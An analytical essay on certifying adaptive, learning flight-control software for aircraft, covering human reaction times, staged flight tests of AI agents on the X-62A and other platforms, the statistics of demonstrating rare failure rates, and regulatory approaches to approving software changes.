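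Pilots need much longer than that. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's 2020 final report on the Boeing 737 MAX describes a Boeing test pilot who took more than 10 seconds in a simulator to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS. This software, which could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal tail, contributed to two fatal crashes. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.

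One pilot's time in one simulator session is weak evidence about the average, but it shows that a skilled pilot can take more than twice the assumed time. Research on drivers suggests that these times vary widely. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 people in a driving simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take back control from automation when asked. The requests were not urgent, and airline pilots have more training, so the figures do not transfer directly to a cockpit. Still, a designer who allows only as much time as the typical person needs will leave slower people without enough.

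Even the four-second assumption is more than six times too long for the slowest of these gusts, and no display or training could close that gap. A person would also be too slow to correct a gust policy that sends a wrong command at the peak of a gust.

An upset, in which the aircraft departs from normal flight, usually develops more slowly. For example, if a fault in the policy drives one aileron up and the other down, the freighter starts to roll. This example assumes the pilot must respond by the time the bank reaches 45°, a common threshold for an upset.

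| Roll rate caused by the fault | Bank after 4 seconds | Bank after 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 3° per second | 12° | 30° |
| 5° per second | 20° | 50° |
| 15° per second | 60° | 150° |

If the aircraft rolls at 3° per second, even a pilot who takes ten seconds to respond does so in time. At 5° per second it reaches 45° of bank after nine seconds, which is enough time for a pilot who responds within four seconds but not for the slower one. At 15° per second it gets there in three seconds, too fast for either pilot. The maker can therefore give pilots time to intervene by limiting the policy's control of the ailerons so that no command rolls the aircraft faster than about 4° per second. Limiting each aileron separately would also reduce how much bending the policy can relieve. A limit on the difference between the two ailerons would reduce it less, because the policy normally moves them together.

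Pilots are not a reliable safeguard even when they have enough time to act. Suppose the policy causes a dangerous roll once in every 10,000 flight hours, and pilots fail to correct one in 100. Uncorrected rolls would then occur at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times the target for a catastrophic failure. Major Adams had minutes to disengage the adaptive system on X-15-3, and he appears to have forgotten. Pilots may also be unable to act. The F-16's ground-collision system has saved pilots who had lost consciousness, which it could not have done if it had waited for their decision.

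### What an adaptive policy can explain

EASA's draft distinguishes two kinds of explanation. *Operational explainability* means giving the system's user the right information, in the right detail, at the right moment. *Development explainability* is the deeper technical account that engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need.

A gust is over before a pilot could read a message about it, so information from the gust policy is useful only between gusts, when a display could show the policy's condition. It could show that the policy is on, that it is using 14° of its 15° of aileron, or that the right wing has been responding 12% less than expected. The pilot could then slow down or change altitude. Ordinary software can calculate this information from the commands and the strain sensors, without an account of what happens inside the network.

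Such a display matters more when the software adapts, because adaptation can hide a fault. Suppose an actuator wears out over several weeks and the policy learns to command more movement to compensate. The crew notice nothing until the policy runs out of aileron travel in a strong gust. The display should show both whether the policy is working and how far it has moved from its approved behaviour.

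It is harder to tell pilots why the system is doing something than to tell them its status. Engineers might add a second program that summarises the policy's behaviour, for example "more aileron because the wing tanks are full". They could test its summaries of a frozen policy against thousands of simulated flights. If the policy learns in flight, however, its behaviour may change while the summarising program stays the same, so the summaries could become wrong without anyone noticing. A plausible but false explanation is worse than none because it encourages the pilot to leave the system on.

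Investigators' work is easier if the aircraft records enough data. ECA and IFALPA ask for a way to reliably reconstruct what an operator saw at any moment. The recorder would therefore have to store the display as well as the policy's memory or current parameters, but these records would show what the policy did more readily than why.

### Training for behaviour that changes

IFALPA wants pilots to know a system's design and behaviour well enough to understand at all times what state the automation is in, without burdensome training or complex new procedures. A frozen policy allows this because pilots can practise in a simulator with the same parameters the aircraft uses, and what they learn applies to every freighter.

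When policies learn in flight, a pilot may fly two freighters on consecutive days whose policies differ, and neither will match the simulator. Pilots cannot train for 18,000 new versions a month. Training could concentrate on what stays the same across versions, such as the greatest aileron movement the policy can command, the warning that it has reached that limit, and how the aircraft flies with the policy off. Instructors could also make the simulated policy fail in several ways within its limits, so that pilots do not learn to expect only one kind of failure.

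Training pilots on the policy's limits works only if those limits are real and narrow. If the policy may do almost anything with the ailerons, pilots will learn little from the training about what to expect. Meeting IFALPA's demand for an immediate way to undo a reconfiguration would help. On a learning aircraft, this could be a switch that restores the approved parameters. But those parameters may suit the aircraft badly if the policy had adapted to a repaired wing, so the manufacturer would have to test the switch back to them as well.

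### Which functions a person can oversee

The time available to intervene mainly limits human oversight, together with the severity of a missed intervention. The table divides the freighter's functions by these two factors.

| Function | Time available | What people can do | Other safeguard needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual aileron commands in a gust | Under a second | Nothing useful | Tested behaviour, and an independent monitor and backup where the wing depends on the policy |
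| Stopping a roll caused by a fault | A few seconds to about 15 | Take over, if the roll is slow enough | A limit on the policy's control of the ailerons, and a monitor wherever a missed takeover could be catastrophic |
| Switching the policy off, slowing down or diverting | Minutes | Decide, with a clear status display | A safe state after switch-off |
| Supervising crewless aircraft | Seconds to minutes, less any delay in the radio link | Answer alerts, if these are few and mostly genuine | On-board protection that works without the supervisor |
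| Withdrawing a version or grounding the fleet | Hours to days | Decide, using records from many aircraft | Monitoring that detects the problem, and a named person with the power to act |

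## Staged flight testing and how much it can prove

People may have too little time to correct an aileron command, but they can decide whether an aircraft flies, within what limits and with whom on board. Military and experimental testers therefore fly a new system under restrictions, loosen them in steps as results come in, and have a named official accept the remaining risk.

Lt. Col. Michael Pacini, who commanded a US Air Force flight test squadron, told Prince in *The AI Test Force* that combat crews would carry all the risk of a new aircraft if testers did nothing, but would never receive it if testing never ended. On this view, testing is partly a decision about who should carry the risk and for how long.

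### Who accepts the risk

A civil authority checks whether a design complies with the rules. If the light-winged freighter missed the target for catastrophic failures by a factor of 100, the FAA would not normally approve it just because it was useful. A military official can accept a risk like that because the aircraft is useful. Under the US Defense Department's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, engineers grade each hazard by severity and probability, and the grade determines who can accept the risk. A program manager can accept a low or medium risk, a program executive officer can accept a serious one, and only the service's acquisition executive can accept a high one. A representative of the system's future users must also agree to serious and high risks.

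The advantage of requiring a signature is that one identifiable person has to decide, but the signature does not make the aircraft any safer. The practice is easier to defend for a test crew than for a freight operation, because test pilots know what they are flying and have ejection seats, while people living under a freighter's approach path have not agreed to the risk.

Civil rules leave some room for the same approach. The FAA notes that companies can gain experience with AI in experimental aircraft without the assurance that scheduled passenger flights would need. Military aviation had no finished route from a successful test to routine service when *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems* (Capdevila Llompart, 2023) found that military work on certifying machine learning lagged behind civil work.

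### Air combat in the X-62A

Staged testing is best documented for the X-62A, the modified F-16 that later flew Singletary and colleagues' safety filter. The first stage took place entirely in simulation. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up to reduce risk before live flight. Eight finalists fought dogfights using software that ranged from hand-written rules to pure machine learning. One entrant used reinforcement learning to train several policies, each specialised in part of a fight, and another policy to choose among them.

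Live flights followed in December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports 12 flights between 1 and 16 December, in which AI agents from two programmes fought simulated opponents. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a pilot on board. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team began with defensive manoeuvres before moving on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

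The agents apparently did not learn in flight, but they changed often between flights. Kohler counts more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, and FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers retrained the AI daily, updated the software overnight and flew it the next morning. In the terms used for the freighter, this was periodic retraining with daily releases.

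The team could work this fast because it did not have to trust the agents. The Air Current reports that the aircraft's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits, and that the Test Pilot School left this system, proven in the late 1990s, unchanged. When the aircraft nears a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that every test was therefore rated "low risk", meaning no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight. A research division within the school leads management of the X-62A programme, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*. Kohler does not name the official who accepted the remaining risk.

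Kohler works in public affairs for the test wing at Edwards, and his article presents the dogfights as proof that AI can fly safely. His evidence is that the safety pilots never had to use their switch to disengage the AI during the dogfights. This leaves out the automatic trips, which are separate from the pilots' switch, and a count of trips per flight would be more informative. DefenseScoop (2024), which covers defence technology, noted that the Pentagon had not answered one of its questions about the agents by the time it published its report. The Air Current's reporting is independent, but Gray, its main source on safety, was a safety pilot in the programme.

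The flights showed that learned agents can fly a fighter aggressively inside a well-guarded envelope, and they let engineers measure how much the simulator differed from the aircraft. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the flights did not include real sensors, uncooperative opponents or missions other than air combat.

### Successors in 2026

Two tests in April 2026 filled part of the first gap. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes HAVE HEAT, in which an AI agent used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the X-62A to intercept another aircraft. HAVE HOLIDAYS put an outside supplier's agent on the X-62A and tested improved rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. The team finished all ground testing for both within three months.

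Lockheed Martin had announced another test in February 2026. In the Have Remy project, students at the Test Pilot School helped the company train an agent to evade missiles, first in a fast simulation engine, then in a detailed F-16 simulator and finally on the X-62A. The Aviationist (2026) reports the company's own claims that training used billions of simulated missions, that engineers tested updates and sent them to the aircraft within hours, and that over 100 test points demonstrated "robust sim-to-real transfer". The Aviationist found it unclear whether the agent was flown and retrained several times or moved from simulator to aircraft only once. This matters because 100 test points on one version are much better evidence than ten on each of ten versions. The project also tried software that compares an agent's behaviour in flight with its behaviour in simulation, which would be useful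 for any learned controller.

### The Gripen E flights

Saab and the German defence company Helsing announced in June 2025 that Helsing's agent, Centaur, had flown a Gripen E fighter three times between 28 May and 3 June. The Swedish Defence Materiel Administration, which buys equipment for the country's armed forces, funded the work. The agent manoeuvred the aircraft in long-range combat exercises and signalled to the pilot when to fire. A safety pilot was on board, and on the third flight the opponent was a real Gripen D.

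Nearly all public information about these flights comes from the two companies. The flights are good evidence that an outside company's agent can work on a modern fighter, which is itself difficult, but three flights can show very little about how often the agent would make a dangerous mistake.

### Two tests in orbit

The space experiments were smaller, but their teams published more about their problems. Astrobee is a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres across that moves through the International Space Station using electric fans. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) report in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* that the US Naval Research Laboratory trained a policy in simulation to move the robot to a chosen position, varying the goal and the robot's mass. NASA requires ground checks of any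 change to Astrobee's software, so the team ran the policy in NASA's simulator and then on an identical robot floating on air bearings over a granite table.

On 27 May 2025 the policy flew for about seven minutes and attempted eight manoeuvres. On the first docking attempt, the robot strayed further from its course than the team's limit, and the software automatically switched to NASA's standard controller, which held the robot still. A human operator started a second attempt, which succeeded. Chapin and colleagues suspect that the station's movement led the robot to misjudge its position, but they could not establish the cause. They also report that the policy was less accurate than the standard controller, though it stayed within the limits for success. The test is most useful for showing that a fallback worked when needed, which the X-62A's dogfights did not show for the pilots' switch.

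InnoCube is a 4.2-kilogram satellite from universities in Würzburg and Berlin. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) trained a policy in simulation to turn the satellite using three reaction wheels, small flywheels that speed up in one direction to rotate it in the other. In the first test, on 30 October 2025, the satellite came within 1° of its target on every axis after 114 seconds and stayed there for the rest of the recording, about four and a half minutes.

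The project had tightened its safety limits after launch, capping rotation at 20° per second on each axis. The policy had not been trained for this cap, so the team retrained it on the ground and uploaded a new version for further tests in December. A separate monitor compared the satellite's data with limits that operators could adjust by radio. If the satellite had broken a limit, the monitor would have switched the controller off and left the satellite idle, which is safe because its solar panels generate enough power even while it tumbles. The monitor never had to switch the controller off. Unsupervised sessions could last at most 15 minutes.

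In two sets of December tests, the new version reached its target in all 13 manoeuvres, while the satellite's ordinary controller managed five with the same 1° tolerance. This comparison greatly overstates the policy's advantage, because engineers had tuned the ordinary controller for a mission whose tightest requirement was 17°, and Djebko and colleagues offer it only as a reference. The comparison with the simulator is more informative. In seven repeated manoeuvres, the satellite took 66 seconds on average to settle, against 34 in simulation. Some wheels did not respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after starting, a delay the model did not include. The team published the flight data, so outsiders can check these figures, which is not possible for the fighter programmes.

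| Programme | Flying reported | When the policy changed | Who oversaw it | Who reported the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A dogfights, 2022–23 | 21 flights | Between flights, sometimes overnight | Air Force Test Pilot School | The Air Force and DARPA, with some outside interviews |
| Gripen E, 2025 | 3 flights | No learning in flight announced | Saab, with Swedish government funding | Saab and Helsing |
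| Astrobee, 2025 | About 7 minutes | Before the flight only | NASA, for a Navy laboratory | The experimenters |
| InnoCube, 2025 | Sessions of up to 15 minutes | On the ground, between October and December | The satellite's operators | The experimenters, with public data |
| Have Remy, 2026 | Over 100 test points | Between tests, within hours | Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin | Lockheed Martin |

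### How many hours a clean record needs

None of these teams claimed to have shown a failure rate of one in ten million hours, and a short calculation explains why they could not have. Suppose a dangerous failure happens at an average rate of *r* per flight hour. The chance of seeing none in *T* hours is

e^(−*rT*)

To have 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below *r* per hour, testers need enough flight hours *T* that a system with failure rate *r* would have only a 5% chance of flying them without a failure. Setting e^(−*rT*) = 0.05 gives *T* = ln(20)/*r*, or about 3/*r*.

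The 300 hypothetical freighters each fly 2,000 hours a year, for a total of 600,000. The last column assumes that they all use the same version of the policy and that nothing goes wrong.

| Failure condition | Target per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | About 2 days |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 6 months |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 50 years |
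| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 5,000 years |

The fleet will fly only 18 million hours before it retires, too few to demonstrate the failure rate required for a hazardous condition. A single failure would raise the required hours from 3/*r* to about 4.7/*r*, and the time needed from 50 years to 79. A maker also needs the evidence before approval, when it has a few test aircraft and no fleet. Five aircraft flying 1,000 hours each in a year without a failure would support a rate of about 6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. If the 21 X-62A flights had each lasted 90 minutes, a clean record would support a rate of about one failure in 10 hours, even before allowing for the daily changes to the software.

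If the freighter's maker releases a new policy every quarter, each version flies 150,000 hours, and a clean record supports a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. This is just inside the factor of two that the FAA allows around the target for major conditions, but the maker has enough flight hours to support it only on the day it withdraws that version. If the policy updates after every flight, each version flies for less than three hours, and a clean record supports a rate of roughly one failure an hour.

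The calculation also assumes that the hours flown adequately represent the dangerous conditions. If gusts strong enough to threaten the light wing occur once in 100,000 hours, a quarter's flying would include only one or two of them, and a clean record would mostly show that the policy does no harm when it isn't needed.

Two papers from 1993 made this limit famous. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued that testing cannot measure failure rates this low in any practical time. They also rejected the most obvious workaround, running several independently written programs and multiplying their failure rates. The multiplication is valid only if the programs fail independently, and showing that takes as much testing as showing the low failure rate directly. The same objection applies to multiplying the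 failure rates of a policy and its monitor.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose testers begin with no idea of the failure rate, so that they treat every value as equally likely. After *T* hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is

*T* / (*T* + *t*)

After 150,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 150,000 without a failure is only 50%. The chance that the fleet will complete its 18 million hours without a failure is less than 1%.

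### Starting where failure is cheap

The table of hours shows that flight testing is more practical for less critical functions than for the light wing. A fleet could confirm the target for the minor class in two days and for the major class in six months, without relying on any theory about neural networks. If the assessor puts the strong-winged freighter's gust policy in the major class, staged flying could supply much of the evidence that its failures are rare enough, provided the maker keeps each version in service for at least six months.

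*Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace told an industry panel that the company's altitude function added no new capability. He said the aim was to test the certification path, in work with the FAA that lasted more than a year.

A low-risk use can produce direct evidence about a dangerous one if engineers record how close each flight came to a limit. Suppose the strong-winged freighters log peak bending in every gust, and it passes 60% of the limit once in 100 hours, 70% once in 10,000 and 80% once in a million. Each extra ten points is a hundred times rarer, so extrapolating the trend gives one exceedance of 100% in 10¹⁰ hours, which is rarer than the catastrophic target requires. The fleet could collect these three data points in a couple of years.

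This seems the best answer to the 3/*r* rule, and engineers already reason similarly about the gusts themselves. But everything beyond 80% is extrapolation, and the trend holds only if the policy and the wing keep behaving the same way in stronger gusts. In the earlier example, airflow separated from the aileron beyond 15°, and extra movement stopped helping. Flights that never needed 15° would show a smooth trend and wouldn't reveal this limit. The light wing also bends differently from the strong one, so its maker would have to show why a trend measured on one applies to the other.

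### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the new policy runs on the aircraft and receives live sensor readings, but an approved controller moves the ailerons. Engineers record what the policy would have done. The maker could therefore gather 150,000 hours in a quarter before the policy moved a control surface.

For a function that only gives advice, such as the Collins altitude network, this is close to a full test. For the gust policy, it tests the parts around the policy better than the policy itself. It would show whether the flight computer delivers commands late, whether a converted network misreads a sensor, and how often the fleet leaves the conditions the policy was trained for. It would also catch any command that is obviously wrong at the start of a gust, such as one that moves the ailerons down instead of up.

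After that first command, the test loses its value, as replayed recordings do, because the wing responds to the approved controller and not to the policy. A simulator could estimate how the wing would have responded to the policy, but the claim then depends on the simulator. The next step is to give the policy a little real control. The maker might let it add up to 2° to the approved controller's command for three months, then 5°, and then the full 15°. Each step limits the damage from a mistake, much as the X-62A team flew defensive manoeuvres before head-on attacks. But 150,000 hours at 2° are weak evidence of what happens at 15°, so the last step still starts with almost no relevant flight record.

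### Evidence from before the first flight

Littlewood and Strigini's even odds apply to testers who start with no opinion about the system's reliability. The freighter's maker would already have an opinion based on proofs, training records and simulation, and it can combine this with the flight record.

Suppose engineers are 90% sure that the policy has no flaw that could destroy the aircraft, and see a 10% chance of a flaw that would destroy it once in a million hours. Their average estimate of the risk is 10% of 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. The policy then flies 150,000 hours without an accident. A flawed policy would have had an 86% chance of the same record, so the probability of a flaw falls only from 10% to 8.7%. To bring the average risk down to 10⁻⁹ per hour, that probability has to fall to 0.1%, which takes 4.7 million accident-free hours on one version, or nearly eight years of fleet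 flying.

Eight years is far better than 5,000, so prior evidence helps a great deal. The calculation also shows that staged testing finds common flaws quickly but is slow to find the rare ones that matter for the light wing. If the flaw caused an accident once in 10,000 hours instead of once in a million, 150,000 accident-free hours would practically rule it out.

The weak point is the 90%, because three of the ten training runs in the example produced policies that broke the twisting limit. A maker with that history could hardly start at 90% without strong tests in between. Jon Damush, who runs the avionics company uAvionix, argued on the same panel as Ford that certification has to accept more computational evidence, such as simulation, because physical testing cannot keep up with the technology. He is right that flying cannot supply all the hours. If a simulated hour counted as a real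 one, Lockheed Martin's billions of simulated missions would easily exceed 3/*r* for a hazardous condition. But simulation and flight can differ. For example, InnoCube took twice as long to settle in orbit as it did in its simulator.

### Carrying credit from one version to the next

A maker that updates every quarter will want to count the hours that earlier versions flew. Suppose it counts half the hours of the previous version, a quarter of the one before that, and so on:

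150,000 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 300,000 hours

The total never exceeds 300,000, so the supported rate never falls below 10⁻⁵, however many years the fleet flies. A more generous discount raises the limit on the total but doesn't remove it.

| Credit kept at each update | Most hours the maker can ever count | Best rate supported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 50% | 300,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
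| 90% | 1.5 million | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 99% | 15 million | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 99.5% | 30 million | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |

To reach the target for hazardous failures, the maker would have to argue that each retrained policy is 99.5% the same as the last in every way that matters for safety. Comparing their commands on recorded flights would not establish this, because two networks can give the same commands in almost every ordinary gust and different ones in a rare gust.

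The maker could instead keep the versions similar by leaving the old policy on board and letting the new one depart from the old command by no more than 0.5°. In the earlier simulator, where each degree of aileron changed bending by 1.875 percentage points, that would limit the immediate difference to about one point. This helps only if the wing damps small differences instead of letting them grow from one cycle to the next, which engineers would have to test. The limit also has to be measured from the version that built up the flight record. If each release could move 0.5° from the one before, the policy could be 2° away after a year even though every update stayed within the limit.

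Flight hours count in full for any component that updates leave unchanged. The X-62A's agents changed overnight, but its safety trips had been the same since the 1990s, so every flight that set one off added to a single record. A freighter's monitor and backup could build up a record in the same way over many versions of the policy, as long as engineers count the occasions on which the monitor had to act. If it acted 3,000 times without a miss, that would support a failure rate of about one in 1,000, the figure assumed for the freighter's monitor. At one unsafe command per 10,000 hours, 3,000 occasions would take 30 million hours of service, so the maker would have to provoke most of them in tests.

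## Who may approve changes after entry into service

Someone must approve each new version of the gust policy before it flies, unless an authority has already waived approval. The main governance dispute about adaptive software in aircraft is over who should approve changes and how much they can approve in advance. EASA wants all learning to happen offline, and the FAA wants every retrained version to go through safety assurance. The US medical device regulator, by contrast, already lets manufacturers release some updates it has never seen.

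### How aviation handles a design change

The FAA approves a *type design*, which consists of the drawings, specifications and other data that define an aircraft. A maker that wants to change the design must first classify the change as minor or major. Section 21.93 of the federal aviation regulations defines a minor change as one with "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major.

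An aircraft maker can have a minor change approved under a method the FAA has accepted, without first sending the agency its data. For a major change, it must submit the data, show that the changed aircraft meets the applicable requirements, and wait for approval. If the FAA would have to investigate nearly the whole aircraft again, the maker needs a new type certificate. Company engineers already approve many changes. In Europe, a design organisation that holds EASA's approval can classify changes itself and approve the minor ones.

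Software also requires change impact analysis and configuration control. The analysis has to cover neighbouring systems as well as the software itself. Under configuration control, every released item has its own identifier, nobody may alter an item without issuing a new identifier, and records list the items on each aircraft.

Suppose the freighter used conventional gust software that rounded airspeed wrongly. A programmer corrects two lines, traces them to one requirement, reruns the three tests for that requirement and issues the program under a new part number. An engineer can read the two lines and judge that the change is minor.

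The process depends on the maker telling the right people what it has changed. During the development of the 737 MAX, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail in one activation from 0.6° to 2.5°. The FAA staff who agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual did not know about the increase.

### Where each step breaks

Suppose the freighter's maker retrains the policy on new mountain gusts and wants to release version 2. The table compares this case with a policy that updates itself after every flight.

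| Step | Retrained on the ground | Learning in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the change | The maker can list the new data and settings, but the change itself is 20,000 new numbers | Nobody proposes the change, so nobody describes it beforehand |
| Classify it | The maker has to test version 2 before it can tell whether the effect is appreciable | The fleet produces 600 changes a day to classify |
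| Analyse the impact | Every requirement on the policy may be affected, and so may other systems | The next flight may leave within hours |
| Test it | The maker has to repeat the full set of tests | Only checks that run on the aircraft are possible |
| Approve it | Possible, but slow | Nobody with the authority to approve it is present |
| Record it | One new identifier per release | Up to 300 different designs in a fleet of 300 |

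For ground retraining, the most awkward step is classifying the change as major or minor. The classification is supposed to determine how much evidence the maker must produce, but for a neural network the maker needs most of that evidence to classify the change. On the light wing, the maker could treat every release as major, because any change in how the policy sheds load may affect structural strength. On the strong wing, a release might turn out to be minor, but the maker would have to run the tests first.

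In-flight learning produces too many updates for the normal approval process. If an engineer spent ten minutes on each update, the fleet would need 100 hours of review a day. An aircraft must also conform to its type design to qualify for a standard airworthiness certificate. If the type design includes the policy's parameters, every freighter stops conforming after its first update.

The maker could avoid this by defining the type design as the learning code, the limits on what it may alter, and the monitor. An update would then be ordinary operation, like an autopilot adjusting trim. This seems legitimate, but the FAA would be approving a range of behaviour, and the maker would need evidence for the whole range.

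### Full approval of every version

Full approval makes the most sense for the light wing. Reviewers outside the company see each version and may notice a missing requirement, such as the twisting limit. After an accident, it is also clear who approved each version.

The main weakness of approval by the authority is delay, because a version with a known flaw keeps flying during the review. Suppose version 1 has a flaw that damages a wing once in a million flight hours, and version 2 corrects it. If the fleet flies another 200,000 hours on version 1 during a four-month review, the expected number of damaged wings is 0.2.

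Releasing version 2 at once also carries a risk, because three out of ten training runs in the earlier example produced a bad policy. If a bad policy damages a wing once in 100,000 hours, an unchecked release leads to an expected 0.6 damaged wings over the same four months, so the review is worth the wait. But if the maker's own tests catch nine out of ten bad policies, only about 4% of the versions that pass are bad. The expected damage then falls to 0.08 wings, and waiting does more harm than good.

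The case for full approval depends heavily on how good the maker's tests are, and an authority can't know that without examining them. Slow reviews also give the maker a reason to save up changes, which makes each release larger and harder to assess.

### A change plan approved in advance

An authority could instead examine the manufacturer's tests once and let the manufacturer apply them to later versions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does something close to this for medical devices. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that manufacturers generally need a new submission when a software change could significantly alter a device's safety and effectiveness. They can avoid resubmitting by including a predetermined change control plan in the original submission.

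According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a predetermined change control plan should describe the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without seeking further authorisation, if it follows the method. The FDA published the final guidance in December 2024 and issued *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) in August 2025. Mondaq's *FDA's Final Guidance Provides Practical Approach for AI-Enabled Devices Implementing Post-Market Modifications* notes that the final text added a section on version control and maintenance to the 2023 draft.

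A plan for the gust policy might look like this, with a rollback procedure as well.

| Part of the plan | What the maker might commit to |
|---|---|
| What may change | The parameters, through retraining on the ground with new gust recordings |
| What may not change | The reward, the sensors, the 15° limit on aileron movement, the monitor and the backup |
| Limits | Commands stay within 0.5° of the originally approved policy, and bending rises no faster than 40 percentage points per second |
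| Tests | Bending, twisting and fatigue, in scenarios that an outside body holds back and replaces regularly |
| Impact | A check of every other system that uses the strain or acceleration readings |
| Release | Ten aircraft for a month, then the rest of the fleet |
| Rollback | All aircraft return to the previous version within two days if a threshold is crossed |

This suits the strong wing best. The maker could correct a weakness on a mountain route within weeks, and the authority could spend its time on the tests and limits. The outside body matters because a maker that reuses its test scenarios every quarter will gradually select policies that do well on the gusts in those scenarios.

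The main weakness is that a gap in the plan affects every release. If each release has a 1% chance of being harmful and still passing the plan's tests, the chance of at least one harmful release among the 20 in five years of quarterly updates is 18%. If the plan tests bending but not twisting, policy B could pass every time, and no reviewer from the authority would see the result.

An update can also follow its change plan exactly and still cause problems in other systems. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives a hypothetical hospital example. A vendor recalibrates a system that scores patients' risk before surgery. The change follows a declared plan and makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. But a second system uses the scores to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses them to set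 alarm thresholds on the ward. Both may now be receiving scores outside the range their makers validated. The risk to patients may have changed even though nobody has substantially modified any single product.

The freighter has a similar connection if it carries the bending estimator, the network that stands in for a failed strain sensor. Its maker trained it on flights with version 1. If version 2 moves the ailerons harder, the accelerometers record patterns that were not in the training data, and the estimates may get worse even though nobody has changed the estimator. The plan's row on impact is meant to catch this, but it works only if the maker knows every system that depends on the policy.

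CERRE also observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the scope of the first assessment. A maker would want a broad plan, since any change outside it needs a new approval. The authority therefore has most of its bargaining power before the first approval, when it has no service experience with the policy.

### Continuous change inside fixed limits

A maker could also ask the authority to approve only the limits and let the policy learn freely within them. The best case for this is the repaired wing at 88% of its design stiffness. Under a change plan, that aircraft would have to wait for a release, and one release for 300 aircraft might not suit a single unusual wing. The case is stronger if the policy only chooses among control laws that engineers have already proved safe, because the proof then covers every version of the policy.

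The main weakness is that nobody reviews what the policy does inside the limits. Suppose a learning policy drifts until typical gusts bend the strong wing to 60% of its limit instead of 50%. The monitor triggers at 67%, so it never acts. If fatigue damage grows with the fourth power of the load, a common approximation, a 20% higher load roughly doubles the damage. If gusts cause all the fatigue, a wing with a life of 60,000 hours would last only about 29,000. The maker could guard against this with a limit on accumulated fatigue, but only if it thought of that before approval.

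Tighter limits reduce this danger but leave the policy less to learn. This arrangement therefore seems defensible mainly where the aircraft can lose the function at any moment without harm, which is true of the strong wing but not of the light one.

### The Navy's framework for continual learning

Goodman and colleagues, at a US Navy aviation research centre, designed a framework that offers a middle course between a change plan and unrestricted learning. Their image classifier contains several networks, each with a reserved set of weights (parameters) that rarely changes and an active set that keeps changing as the network learns from new images.

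The active weights replace the reserved ones only if three conditions hold. First, a human supervisor has approved the swap, unless someone has turned that requirement off. Second, the active weights meet the safety and performance standards. Third, the reserved weights either fail those standards or perform worse than the active ones while the system is set to seek the best performance. A run-time monitor also keeps a test set from the original training to detect when a network has forgotten something. The monitor can alert users, order retraining or shut the system down.

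In the retraining tests on rotated digits, Goodman and colleagues started a set of networks on rotations of up to 20° and then increased the rotation. Retraining helped only when the images changed slowly, and even then its benefit depended on how quickly it replaced old data. With slow replacement or no retraining, the monitor reported that the system no longer met its specification.

These results are weak evidence for aircraft. Each retraining result is an average of three runs, and the task has no feedback loop. The two settings also differ less clearly than their names imply, since the rotation rose by 10° per step in the "quickly changing" images and by 5° to 20° in the "slowly changing" ones. Goodman and colleagues leave the framework's prediction and certification parts, which matter most for approval, to later experiments.

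The retained test set is still a good idea for the freighter. An aircraft that had spent a month over the ocean could run simulated mountain gusts overnight and reject new parameters that handled them worse. But retraining would help least after sudden damage, such as a jammed aileron, if it also lags behind fast changes in flight control.

If a human must approve each swap, the framework is a quick form of version-by-version approval; otherwise it allows continuous change within fixed tests. A navy can appoint its own supervisor, but a freight airline's mechanic has no authority to approve a change to the type design. If each of the 300 freighters produced one proposed swap a week, the maker would need authorised staff to decide on 300 a week, each for a slightly different policy.

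### What European law carries over to aircraft

The EU's AI Act imposes a duty and grants a permission for systems that keep learning after sale. Article 15(4) requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the Act calls a feedback loop. The freighter would have such a loop if it learned from the strain sensor that reads 20% low, because its smaller aileron movements would affect the data it learned from next.

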